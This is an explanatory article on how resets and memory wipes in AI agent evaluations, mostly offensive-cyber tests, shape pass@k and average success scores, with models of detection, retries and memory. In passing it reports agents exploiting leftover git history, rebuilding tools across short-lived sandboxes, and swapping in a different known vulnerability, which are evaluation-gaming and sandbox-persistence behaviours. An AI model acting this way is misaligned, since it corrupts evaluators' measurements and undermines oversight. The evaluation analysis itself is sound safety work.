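# Do environment resets overstate or understate what AI agents can do in the real world?

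## What does resetting a test environment change?

Researchers measure what AI agents can do by giving them tasks in artificial environments, such as a software project with a bug in it, a simulated airline booking desk, or a small computer network with a weakness to exploit. The same agent may succeed on one try and fail on the next, so testers run each task several times. Before each attempt, they usually do an environment reset, which restores the environment to its starting state, and a memory wipe, which removes what the agent learned in earlier attempts.

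Some people think resets overstate what an agent can do, because in a real attack on a company a wrong password can lock an account and a clumsy scan can alert the defenders, while in the test a reset erases the effects of every failure. Others think resets understate it, because a real attacker who fails can come back the next day knowing what went wrong. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where test scores can affect safety decisions. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI relied partly on tests of this kind when it placed its new model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which triggers stricter safeguards.

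### One test from start to reset

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. This software, called a harness or scaffold, repeatedly passes the model's commands to tools and returns the output to the model until the task ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together. The agent's commands normally run inside a sandbox, an environment isolated so that they can't do harm outside it. The sandbox often consists of containers, which are lightweight software packages that behave like separate small computers.

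Two common types of cyber test are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) and cyber ranges. A CTF is a self-contained security puzzle in which the agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a secret string, the "flag", which proves that the break-in worked. A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test attacks that take many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range named "The Last Ones" because even expert-level CTFs test single skills, whereas real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Its attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, from reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to stealing data from an internal database.

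The word "range" is used for exercises of very different complexity. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) applies it to exercises as simple as breaking into a WordPress site by guessing passwords. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes networks of more than 20 machines. It also adds AI defenders that watch for intruders and respond during an attack, whereas static ranges have no active defenders.

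Inspect is the testing software that UK AISI's *Sandboxing* documents. For a simple capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise with a vulnerable web server, a tester can define one container for the agent to work in and another for the victim. Inspect starts both, copies in the files, including the flag on the victim's side, and runs a setup script. The model stays outside the containers, and only the commands it requests go into them.

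Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes an attempt at a task in Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level CTF tasks. The agent issues a command, reads the output and updates its memory, which holds the original instructions and the last three exchanges. Without hints, it gets at most 15 rounds. A grader compares the string the agent submits with the real flag and awards 1 or 0. When the task ends, Inspect deletes the containers and the network between them. The next attempt gets a new network and new containers, with the same files in the same places.

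Nothing resets during an attempt. If the agent crashes the web server in round four, the server is still down in round five, and the agent may still remember crashing it. The limits on an attempt's length vary widely. Cybench allows 15 rounds, while an attempt at "The Last Ones" can be allowed 100 million tokens (units of text the model reads or writes), with the harness condensing older material as the agent works. An attempt that long leaves room for many failures and recoveries before a reset.

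### Two resets and four situations

Testers restore the environment and wipe the agent's memory at the same time, but the two operations do different things. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as two nested loops. The outer loop counts attempts, and its first instruction empties the agent's memory. The inner loop counts actions within an attempt and adds each action and its result to that memory. If a tester deleted the instruction that empties memory, the agent would have carried memory, meaning any record of earlier attempts, without any change to the target. A tester could also leave the target as the last attempt left it and give it to an agent with no carried memory.

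That makes four combinations, each with a counterpart outside the laboratory or inside it.

| | Memory wipe | Carried memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment reset** | The standard test: ten attempts at a CTF, each with new containers and an empty transcript | Rehearsal on a copy: an attacker installs the victim's software at home and practises, keeping notes |
| **Environment kept** | A newcomer on a target already under attack: a second intruder finds accounts that someone else's guesses have locked | A persistent attacker on a live target: the same group returns to the same company, with its notes, after the first intrusion fails |

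Testers can end up in the bottom left cell by accident. Anthropic advises starting each attempt from a clean environment, partly because leftover files and exhausted resources can make several attempts fail for the same irrelevant reason. Leftovers can also help an agent. In some internal tests, the company saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the project's log of past changes) left by earlier attempts. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses a similar leak on the open web. Some commercial sites automatically turn search queries into permanent pages, so an agent's searches can leave a trail of guesses that a later agent, with no memory of the first, may find. Wiping an agent's memory therefore doesn't remove all the information from earlier attempts unless the environment is fully reset too.

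### Average success rate and pass@k

Several attempts at each task yield more than one possible score. The average success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The other common score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

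An agent that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row, so its pass@10 is 65%. Its pass@3 is 27% and its pass@30 is 96%. These values of k are typical. Among the evaluations that Wei and colleagues list, Cybench used 3 attempts, OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini used 12, and Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30.

In practice nobody knows p. Testers have a fixed number of runs, n, of which c succeeded. The obvious move is to put the observed rate c/n into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this comes out too low on average. They used a different estimator:

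pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs, picked at random from the n without picking any run twice, are all failures. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole experiment, the estimator equals 1 − (1 − p)^k exactly. With 2 successes in 20 runs, it puts pass@10 at 76%, where the naive formula gives 65%. The gap is a reminder of how little 20 runs say about a rare success.

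Averaging over tasks can also mislead, because agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass@10 scores. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each of ten tasks has a pass@10 of 65%. An agent that always solves one task and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but its score stays at 10% however many attempts it gets. Real collections of tasks fall in between. Chen and colleagues found that Codex, an early programming model, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard, a hundred attempts would have solved practically all of them. On three sample problems, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred attempts at the last problem give about a 39% chance of solving it.

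Programmers rarely write a correct function on the first try; they look at the error and fix it. Chen and colleagues used pass@k to approximate this process by giving a model many separate attempts and running automatic tests to find one that worked. This assumes that a failed attempt uses only computing time, which seems fair for a short function on a programmer's own machine. But each attempt started from the original problem alone, so the approximation leaves out the step of looking at the error.

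Both kinds of reset are what make the formula valid. Restoring the environment keeps the task equally hard each time, and wiping the memory keeps one attempt from influencing the next. Without them the chance of success can change from attempt to attempt, and the probability of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ),

where p₂ is the chance on the second attempt given that the first failed, and so on. Lessons from failure would push the later terms up. Locked accounts and alert defenders would push them down. When Wei and colleagues let an agent revise its instructions after each failure, they had to drop the estimator for just this reason and count directly whether any attempt in the sequence had succeeded.

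### GPT-6 Astra under both scores

A test of GPT-6 Astra that the security lab Irregular ran with OpenAI, published in September 2026, shows how much the choice of score matters. One part was CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes simulated networks with realistic security controls and defensive monitoring, which make the scenarios much closer to an actual intrusion than a CTF is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% and solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 27% and, according to OpenAI, solved 6 at least once.

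Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but it failed in about four attempts out of ten. Its improvement over Sol also depends on the score used, since the average success rate more than doubled while the number of scenarios solved rose by half. If the average weights all scenarios equally, Astra succeeded in about 66% of attempts on the nine scenarios it could solve, compared with 45% for Sol on its six. Much of the progress was therefore in reliability on scenarios that were already solvable. Irregular does not say how many attempts "at least once" covers, so the 9 out of 10 is a pass@k score with an unknown k.

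Results were more uneven on the smaller tasks in the same evaluation, which Irregular calls Atomic Challenges. Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. Its average success rate was 100% in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evasion, close to Sol's 51%. Both unsolved challenges must therefore have been evasion tasks. This makes the 20 out of 22 less reliable as a forecast of real-world success, because failing to evade a defence could give an attacker away.

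On a third suite, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34.

Some scores credit the best of several attempts without being called pass@k. For ExploitBench, a test of 41 vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine, OpenAI pools what the model achieved over five attempts and gives full credit for a vulnerability if any attempt reached complete control. OpenAI does use the label for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, where Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at pass@4 and Sol solved 68.7%. The reported cost includes the text generated in all four attempts, so it accounts for the computing used by retries. A failed attempt has no other consequence because the target is restored.

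### Stateful and non-stateful targets

Whether a real attacker could retry like this depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish stateful targets from non-stateful ones. A stateful target keeps the effects of earlier actions and cannot be reset. Their examples are a login page that locks accounts after several failures and a website that blocks an attacker's internet address when it detects an SQL injection, an attempt to smuggle database commands in through a form. A non-stateful target is one the attacker can restore or copy, so every attempt can start from the same state. Their examples are taking apart a program on one's own machine and cracking hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store passwords. An attacker with a stolen file of hashes can keep guessing without being detected.

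They use pass@k for non-stateful targets but set k = 1 for stateful ones, because they assume the attacker has one chance and must do all the practising beforehand. This simplification is useful but strict, since a login page that locks an account at the fifth wrong password still allows four mistakes.

The boundary between stateful and non-stateful targets is also less clear than the examples suggest. Password guessing appears on both sides, since Wei and colleagues classify as non-stateful an agent that imitates QakBot, a malicious program that guesses passwords against network services. The classification seems to depend more on how the particular target responds and whether the attacker can get a copy of it than on the technique. They also note that an attacker can use reconnaissance to build a replica of a victim's system and train on it, which turns part of an attack on a stateful target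 into work on a non-stateful one.

### Too high or too low for whom?

A test score overstates an agent's ability in a particular real situation if the same agent, with the same tools and computing budget, would succeed less often there than the score, and understates it if the agent would succeed more often. Any claim that a score overstates or understates ability therefore has to specify the situation. For example, the agent discussed earlier has p = 0.1 and a pass@10 of 65%. If an intruder using it has only one chance at a live system, 65% is far too high, and the average success rate of 10% is a better guide, provided that the test target resembles the real one. If the intruder has a copy of the victim's software and can keep notes between attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is probably higher than 65%, as long as the notes help more than they mislead.

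A persistent attacker on a live target is the hard case, because each failure can both teach the attacker something and make the next attempt harder. Under the formula with changing probabilities, a test score could therefore be above or below the attacker's success rate. The direction of the error depends on the attacker, the number of attempts, the record of earlier attempts, and whether the target keeps the effects of failure.

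## Why might free retries overstate capability?

When an agent fails a standard test, the tester restores the environment and the agent starts again. A real intruder whose guesses have locked an account can't reset it this way. This difference is the basis of an argument that a test score is a conservative upper bound on real-world success. The argument works only if failures have no consequences in the test but do outside it, and if nothing else in the test holds the agent back. A large enough handicap would outweigh the benefit of unlimited retries.

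AISI has come close to making this argument, though it does not call its scores an upper bound. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI added that its ranges are easier targets than real networks because they lack active defenders and defensive tools, and do not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore could not be sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, had already listed poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of CTFs.

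Wei and colleagues make the narrower point that attackers don't get free retries on a stateful target, but they don't conclude that test scores are too high. They mainly argue that safety audits underestimate the risk, because attackers can improve their agents in ways the audits leave out.

AISI's caveat about missing alarms is separate from the point about retries, since a tester could ban retries and still use a range without alarms. Without alarms, the agent can scan noisily or guess passwords during an attempt without anyone reacting. A free retry comes between attempts, when the tester restores the target.

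### Scores that give credit for retries

Free retries raise pass@k but not the average success rate, which every failure lowers. The objection that they overstate capability therefore applies only to pass@k and similar scores, and how much it matters depends on which scores developers publish.

Many AI evaluations published in early 2025 reported pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic reports mentioned above, which used 12 and 30 attempts per task, Wei and colleagues list the British and American government institutes' report on OpenAI's o1, which used 10. An agent with a 5% chance of solving each task on any one attempt would score about 40% with 10 attempts, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30.

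The 2026 system cards use both kinds of score. OpenAI often credits GPT-6 Astra with the best of several attempts, though it also gives pass@1 for SRE-Bench and an average for Irregular's attack scenarios. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies more on averages. In one test, the model had to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits, with five attempts at each of 50 groups of crashes. It succeeded in 245 of the 250 attempts, or 98%. Retries hardly matter at that rate, because counting a group as solved if any of its five attempts succeeded could raise the score by at most two percentage points.

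Both companies also use ExploitBench, but their scores are hard to compare. Each reports the share of intermediate and final goals that a model reached for each browser vulnerability, but OpenAI pools five attempts and Anthropic pools three, chosen at random. Anthropic also reports that, without pooling, Mythos 5.1 achieved complete control in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. In half of those runs, the harness prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. OpenAI's pooled score for Astra is 100%, but this doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

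For tests like these, free retries are also fairly realistic, because an attacker can run the browser software at home and crash it a thousand times without alerting anyone. Scores might still be too high for reasons unrelated to retries, since the finished exploit must work on the victim's machine and Anthropic's Firefox test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and other defences. Free retries are more likely to overstate capability in simulated company networks, where each failed attempt represents an intrusion that somebody might have noticed. Irregular's attack scenarios, on which Astra's two scores differed so much, simulate such networks.

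### What detection does to pass@k

A simple model shows how much a risk of detection would lower the chance of success. Suppose an attacker plans up to k attempts at one target. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability d, for example because the defenders notice the intruder and shut off access. The attacker gets another attempt only after a failure that did not end the campaign, which happens with probability

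r = (1 − p)(1 − d).

To succeed on the third attempt, for instance, the attacker must get through two such failures and then succeed, which has probability r²p. Adding up the chances for all k attempts gives

P = p + pr + pr² + … + pr^(k−1) = p(1 − r^k) / (1 − r).

If a failure never ends the campaign, d = 0 and the formula gives pass@k. If the first failure always ends it, d = 1 and the formula gives p, the average success rate. In this model, pass@k is therefore an upper bound on the attacker's real chance of success, and p is a lower bound.

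An agent with p = 0.1 and ten planned attempts has a 65% chance of success if d = 0, 46% if one failure in ten ends the campaign, and 34% if one in five does. The chance falls because the agent makes fewer attempts on average before succeeding, being shut out or reaching the limit. This average is (1 − r^k)/(1 − r), which falls from 6.5 to 4.6 and then 3.4. Multiplying it by p gives the chance of success.

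As the number of planned attempts k grows, an attacker's chance of success approaches p / (p + d(1 − p)). With p = 0.1 and d = 0.1, this limit is 53%, whereas pass@k would approach 100%.

The effect also depends strongly on how good the agent is:

| Success per attempt (p) | Attempts planned (k) | d = 0 (pass@k) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 65% | 46% | 34% |
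| 0.6 | 10 | over 99% | 94% | 88% |

The 63% in the top row and the 65% below it are almost the same, but a 10% risk of detection removes most of the 63% and less than a third of the 65%. The risk matters little for an agent that usually succeeds on its first attempt, so a pass@k score is most likely to exaggerate the danger to a defended target when it comes from rare successes over many attempts.

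The model assumes that every failure is equally risky, though a defender may ignore one odd login and react to the tenth. It also assumes that p is constant, so the attacker learns nothing and the target gets no harder. And the value of p comes from a test in which alarms have no effect during an attempt. If an attack has 32 steps, like "The Last Ones", and defenders have a 2% chance of stopping it at each step, it avoids being stopped only 52% of the time (0.98^32). In that case, even the average success rate in the test would be nearly double the real one. Removing retries would not correct this, because the error arises within a single attempt.

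### How often do defenders notice?

The size of d depends on the monitoring, and it can be close to zero. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports a test on a separate copy of the institute's research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to a virtual machine, and used AI models to look for ways to reach other researchers' data. An agent worked autonomously in one approach, while in another a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. Both approaches uncovered a flaw that let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. One model found the attack for less than £150 in computing costs.

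A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on individual machines, correctly flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. Ordinary tests don't penalise this kind of retrying. The same agent might therefore have gone unnoticed at one company and been detected at another. This was one exercise on one platform, and an alert doesn't prove that anyone would have stopped the intruder in time.

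*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also includes the defenders' response, comparing an attacking agent's results on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On two simulated networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. On a more elaborate company network, it advanced about three times more slowly and compromised 45% fewer machines when there were defenders.

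These effects are large, but the consequences of failure explain only part of them. The defenders also hardened the machines, so they could close a weakness before the attacker made a mistake. Detecting the attacker wasn't always enough to stop it. A smaller defender model noticed the intruder on the company network ten times faster than the leading model did, but then failed to replace the network's credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. In the formula, d is therefore the chance that someone notices a failure and responds well enough to end the campaign. Most of the paper's authors work for security companies, including the one that supplied the more elaborate networks, so independent replication would be useful.

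Stronger security controls do not necessarily make an agent fail. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved a better-protected range, with no deliberately planted route, in every completed run. An agent that succeeds every time doesn't need retries, although a live defender might still interrupt it partway through.

### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

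Besides getting locked out of accounts, agents doing ordinary work can use up resources or destroy things. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of such features in tests run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder than benchmark tasks, and gave each task a "messiness score" equal to the number of these features it had.

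Three of the features bear directly on free retries:

- A task is *resource limited* if success depends on using something that runs out and can't easily be replaced, such as a fixed number of guesses. The ordinary limits on time, tokens and cost don't count.
- It is *not easily resettable* if the agent would find it difficult to return to the starting state by itself, without having planned for this in advance. Obviously foolish actions, such as deleting the whole environment, don't count.
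- It has *irreversible mistakes available* if a fairly weak human worker, at the 20th percentile of people with the right background, would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering their achievable score in the first half of the work.

All three concern what happens within one attempt. The tester can still restore everything afterwards.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, with success rates about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness. The tasks were fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 out of 16 for messiness with none above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the relationship continued beyond the tested range, which nobody has shown, agents would do much worse on real projects than on the benchmark.

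But this doesn't measure the effect of irreversible mistakes alone, because the score adds them to 13 other features, such as unclear grading and the need to coordinate in real time. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the features partly because they seemed likely to be hard for the models of the time. The measured relationship is therefore probably too strong, and it may not hold for much older or newer models. The newest models they tested date from 2025. By then, success rates on tasks of under an hour had risen by about 40 percentage points since January 2023 for both messier and less messy tasks, so messiness lowered the scores without visibly slowing progress.

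The researchers' other observations are mixed. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while probing it sparingly, which fits the idea that agents struggle when they can't try things freely. But intuition about difficulty can be wrong. When the researchers scrambled the file names in a search task and made the question vaguer, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had included a name that led the model to search for the wrong text.

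More recently, Anthropic's staff saw Claude Mythos 5.1 take fewer reckless actions in everyday use than earlier models, but the largest group of related problems involved the model destroying its own work. They also saw it repeatedly try actions that weren't working. Resetting the environment after each test attempt undoes the damage from both. On a real project, someone has to redo the lost work, and a login page that counts wrong passwords could lock the model out.

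If agents do worse at real work than on tests, resets are not necessarily the cause. In January 2026, one of the METR paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR that it is hard to make automatically graded tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. Developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so models become especially good at such tasks. OpenAI also suspects that some of Astra's ExploitBench results are too high because the model may have seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one and used that instead.

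### Robots without resets

Researchers in robot learning faced the problem of resets years before anyone tested language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually divide training into episodes and return the system to a starting state after each one. In a simulation, this takes a single command. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Leave no Trace* that with a physical robot, a person or a pre-programmed routine must put everything back. They proposed training a second set of behaviours to return the robot to its starting state, so that it could keep practising without help.

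Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning without regular resets is difficult even when the task and the physics never change. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) gives part of the reason. Ordinary training resets the environment every few hundred or few thousand steps, but training without regular resets may do so only every few hundred thousand steps, or only once at the beginning. The robot then rarely tries the task from the start, so it gets much less direct feedback on how well it is doing. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) measures how performance drops when resets are unavailable.

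This history shows that resets are help that someone has to provide. It is weaker evidence of how far off today's agents' scores are, because the robots needed resets to learn a skill, while a tested language model has already finished its training. Removing resets could lower performance much less for an agent that can reason about how to undo its own mistakes.

### Attackers who can afford to fail

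For many attackers, a failed attempt does cost almost nothing. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a low success rate can then make a model look safer than it is, and proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. In one of Irregular's challenges, involving a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81 on average, or about $224 per success. In a harder challenge, the model had to move through a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success.

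These are averages, and an unlucky attacker would pay more. At 1.7% per run, the attacker would need about 175 runs, costing roughly $670, for a 95% chance of at least one success. The estimates may also rest on very few successes. A rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs or four in 96, and with so few successes the true cost could be several times higher or lower. Even so, ordinary criminals can afford sums of this size, and the cost is falling. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of its predecessor's, assuming the same price per token.

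Irregular gives several reasons why attackers might be able to keep trying. They can attack many systems at once, and a failed attempt may leave the target unchanged and the way in still open. Victims often can't tell who attacked them. Defenders also have to find the real threats among many failed attacks and a lot of harmless traffic, which can take more resources than the attacks themselves. The basic alerting system in AISI's exercise raised no alerts, which is consistent with this.

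In the detection model, this reply holds for attackers who will accept any victim. If one failure in ten gets the attacker shut out, then at the network challenge's 4.16% success rate, an attacker who needs to break into one particular company has about a 30% chance of ever succeeding, whatever the budget. But an attacker who will accept any victim can move on to the next company after being shut out. Each attempt still has a 4.16% chance of success and costs about $40, so the expected cost per success remains $965 regardless of d. This assumes that finding a new target is free and that victims don't warn each other. If they share the attacker's internet addresses or methods, a failure at one company makes the next attack harder.

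Irregular makes an exception for targeted operations. When a skilled group, often linked to a state, goes after a specific live system, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, close that route permanently or cause legal and political trouble. The attacker then needs a very high probability of success in only a few attempts, and cost may matter much less. So Irregular and the critics of free retries may both be right about the same 1.7%, because they have different attackers in mind.

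### Other limits on the tested agent

Even for a targeted attack, a score is an upper bound only if the test gives the agent everything a real attacker would have. OpenAI describes its capability evaluations as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different harness might reveal abilities the tests missed. Kwa and colleagues called their results a reasonable lower bound because they had made only a limited effort to get the best out of each model. AISI stopped its range attempts at 100 million tokens while Mythos Preview was still making progress, and expected it to get further with a larger budget.

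These statements don't contradict the argument about retries. OpenAI asks how well the model might do with better preparation, while critics of free retries ask how it would do against a target that reacts. Both effects apply when a well-prepared attacker targets a defended company, and they push the result in opposite directions. The attacker's actual performance could therefore fall below a lower bound on laboratory performance or above an upper bound based on free retries.

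With more money and effort, a tester could supply most of the missing advantages without changing how attempts begin. The memory wipe is an exception because it is part of the reset that makes retries free. On its tenth attempt, an agent faces an undamaged target but has no information about why the first nine attempts failed.

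## What does a reset erase that a real attacker would keep?

An intruder who spends a week failing to break into a company usually learns things such as which machines it runs, which passwords work and which ideas are dead ends. Wiping a tested agent's memory between attempts erases this knowledge, which is the basis for the argument that resets understate capability. If a real attacker gets several tries and learns something useful from each failure, they become more likely to succeed with each attempt, whereas the test repeatedly measures a first attempt.

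If failures can only give the attacker useful information, every later attempt is at least as likely to succeed as the first, so pass@k is a lower bound on the chance of success. It was an upper bound in the detection model because failures there could only hurt the attacker.

### What each operation removes

The memory wipe and the environment reset destroy different things, and notes from earlier attempts could replace only some of them.

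| Gain from a failed attempt | What removes it in a test | What notes alone would bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the target's machines and services | Memory wipe | All of it, since the restored target has the same layout |
| Routes ruled out | Memory wipe | All of them, if the agent recorded them correctly |
| Passwords and keys | Memory wipe, and also the environment reset if the agent created or changed them | Those that were on the target from the start |
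| Tools the agent wrote or repaired | Both: the files go with the agent's container, and the memory wipe removes the knowledge of how to rebuild them | Instructions for rebuilding them |
| Footholds | Environment reset | Instructions for regaining them |

People who build attack agents put considerable work into preserving the first two. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent that draws a graph of the network as it explores. The agent adds each new machine or service as a node, attaches later findings to it, and uses the graph to plan its next task. *AWE* (2026) describes an agent for attacking websites that records every input it has tried, the result, and the filters it thinks the site applies. It also keeps a longer-term record of which tricks got past which defences on other sites. Its designers compare this to how a real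 adversary builds knowledge. A strict memory wipe would remove that record too, even though the record holds general experience and not just the answer to one test.

A reset can also erase the agent's tools. When Inspect deletes the containers after an attempt, it deletes the agent's own working machine along with the victim's, whereas a real attacker still has their laptop and scripts after a failed intrusion. Losing these tools may mostly just slow a capable agent down. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) mentions an incident, reported by OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which an agent rebuilt its tools across a series of short-lived sandboxes.

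Wei and colleagues describe a loop in which the line mem ← ∅ wipes the agent's memory, but they also found a way to pass on lessons while keeping the wipe. After each failure, the model reads the transcript and rewrites the task instructions for the next attempt. That attempt still starts with an empty memory, but its prompt contains the lesson. This method solved more tasks than plain repetition, and they concluded that pass@k scores from independent attempts don't fully capture the threat an agent poses.

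### Twenty possible routes

A simple example shows how much remembering dead ends can help. Suppose there are 20 equally likely routes into a system, only one of them works, and each attempt tests one. An agent without memory picks a route at random every time, so it may test the same dead end repeatedly. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/20, so the agent needs 20 attempts on average and has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of succeeding within ten.

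If one of 20 routes works, an agent that carries memory between attempts can cross off each route that fails. Its chance of success is 1/20 on the first attempt, 1/19 on the second if the first failed, and keeps rising as routes are eliminated. The working route is equally likely to come anywhere in its search, so the agent needs (1 + 20)/2 = 10.5 attempts on average and has a 50% chance of succeeding within ten. It is certain to succeed by the twentieth attempt, while an agent without memory has only a 64% chance of succeeding by then.

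With n routes, remembering which ones failed cuts the average number of attempts from n to (n + 1)/2, a saving of less than half. Memory helps more when an attacker wants to be nearly sure of getting in. With 20 routes, a 95% chance takes 19 attempts with memory and 59 without.

Assuming that the agent picks at random overstates how well it would do without memory, because language models pick some ideas more often than others. If the agent chose the same wrong route half the time and spread its other choices evenly over the remaining 19, each attempt would succeed with probability 1/38, and it would need 38 attempts on average. With memory, it would waste at most one attempt on that route and need no more than 11 on average.

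Wei and colleagues also note that repeated attempts help only if they differ. They trained a model on 33 of its own successful transcripts. After ten passes, it did better on a single attempt at the development tasks, which included those it had trained on, but its solutions were less varied and its pass@k was lower for larger values of k. Such a model could score much lower on independent attempts than it would if someone told it what it had already tried.

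### Five stages in a row

Keeping partial successes can save far more attempts than remembering dead ends. Suppose an attack has five stages, the agent passes each with probability 0.5, and an attempt ends at the first failure. An agent that starts afresh each time has a 1/32 chance of passing all five stages in one attempt, so it needs 32 attempts on average.

Now suppose solved stages stay solved, so each new attempt continues from the stage where the last one failed. The agent fails each stage once on average before passing it, so it averages five failed attempts before the one that succeeds, or six in total. Within ten attempts, it has a 91% chance of success, compared with 27% when it starts over each time.

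The gap widens with the length of the chain because one average grows exponentially and the other only linearly. With n stages, each passed with probability p, the averages are

1/pⁿ when starting afresh, and 1 + n(1 − p)/p when solved stages stay solved.

If each stage has a 50% chance of success, lengthening the chain from five stages to ten raises the average number of attempts needed from 32 to 1,024 for an agent that starts over each time, but only from 6 to 11 for an agent that keeps its progress.

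Losing progress at each reset matters more in longer attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers a 7-step attack on an industrial control system as well as the 32-step attack on a company network. If an agent passed each step with probability 0.9 and every failure ended the attempt, the short attack would take an average of 2.1 attempts starting from scratch each time and 1.8 with progress kept. The long attack would take 29 attempts from scratch and 4.6 with progress kept. Real agents can retry a failed step within the same attempt, so the true gap is probably smaller.

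Solved stages can stay solved for two reasons. On a live target, the attacker may still have the foothold. On a restored target the foothold is gone, but an agent that has its old transcript can repeat the commands that worked. The average of six attempts assumes that this replay never fails. Suppose instead that the agent repeats each solved stage successfully with probability q, and that a failed replay also ends the attempt. After a failure with m stages already solved, getting back to the same point takes 1/q^m attempts on average, so the average total is

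1 + (1 + 1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³ + 1/q⁴).

Suppose a task has five steps, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting past each one it hasn't yet solved. If it starts over after every failure and remembers nothing, it needs 32 attempts on average to finish. If it remembers the steps it has solved and can always repeat them, it needs six. If it repeats each solved step only with probability q, the average rises to 7.2 attempts at q = 0.9 and 12.5 at q = 0.7. At q = 0.5 it is 32, the same as with no memory.

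How reliable a replay is depends on why the stage was hard. If the agent had to find a password, the password should almost always work a second time. If the stage relied on an exploit that crashes the target program half the time, remembering the exploit doesn't make it more stable. The large savings in the five-stage example therefore apply to attacks that are hard because the agent has to find things out.

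Both examples also assume that the target stays the same. A live target may change between attempts. If a defender removes the attacker's foothold and closes the route used to gain it, the attacker is back at an earlier stage.

### Progress left by another model

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made in a target. The observation comes from *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which returned to a set of CTFs that the researchers had earlier given to people assisted by chatbots. Those people almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours to work on them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

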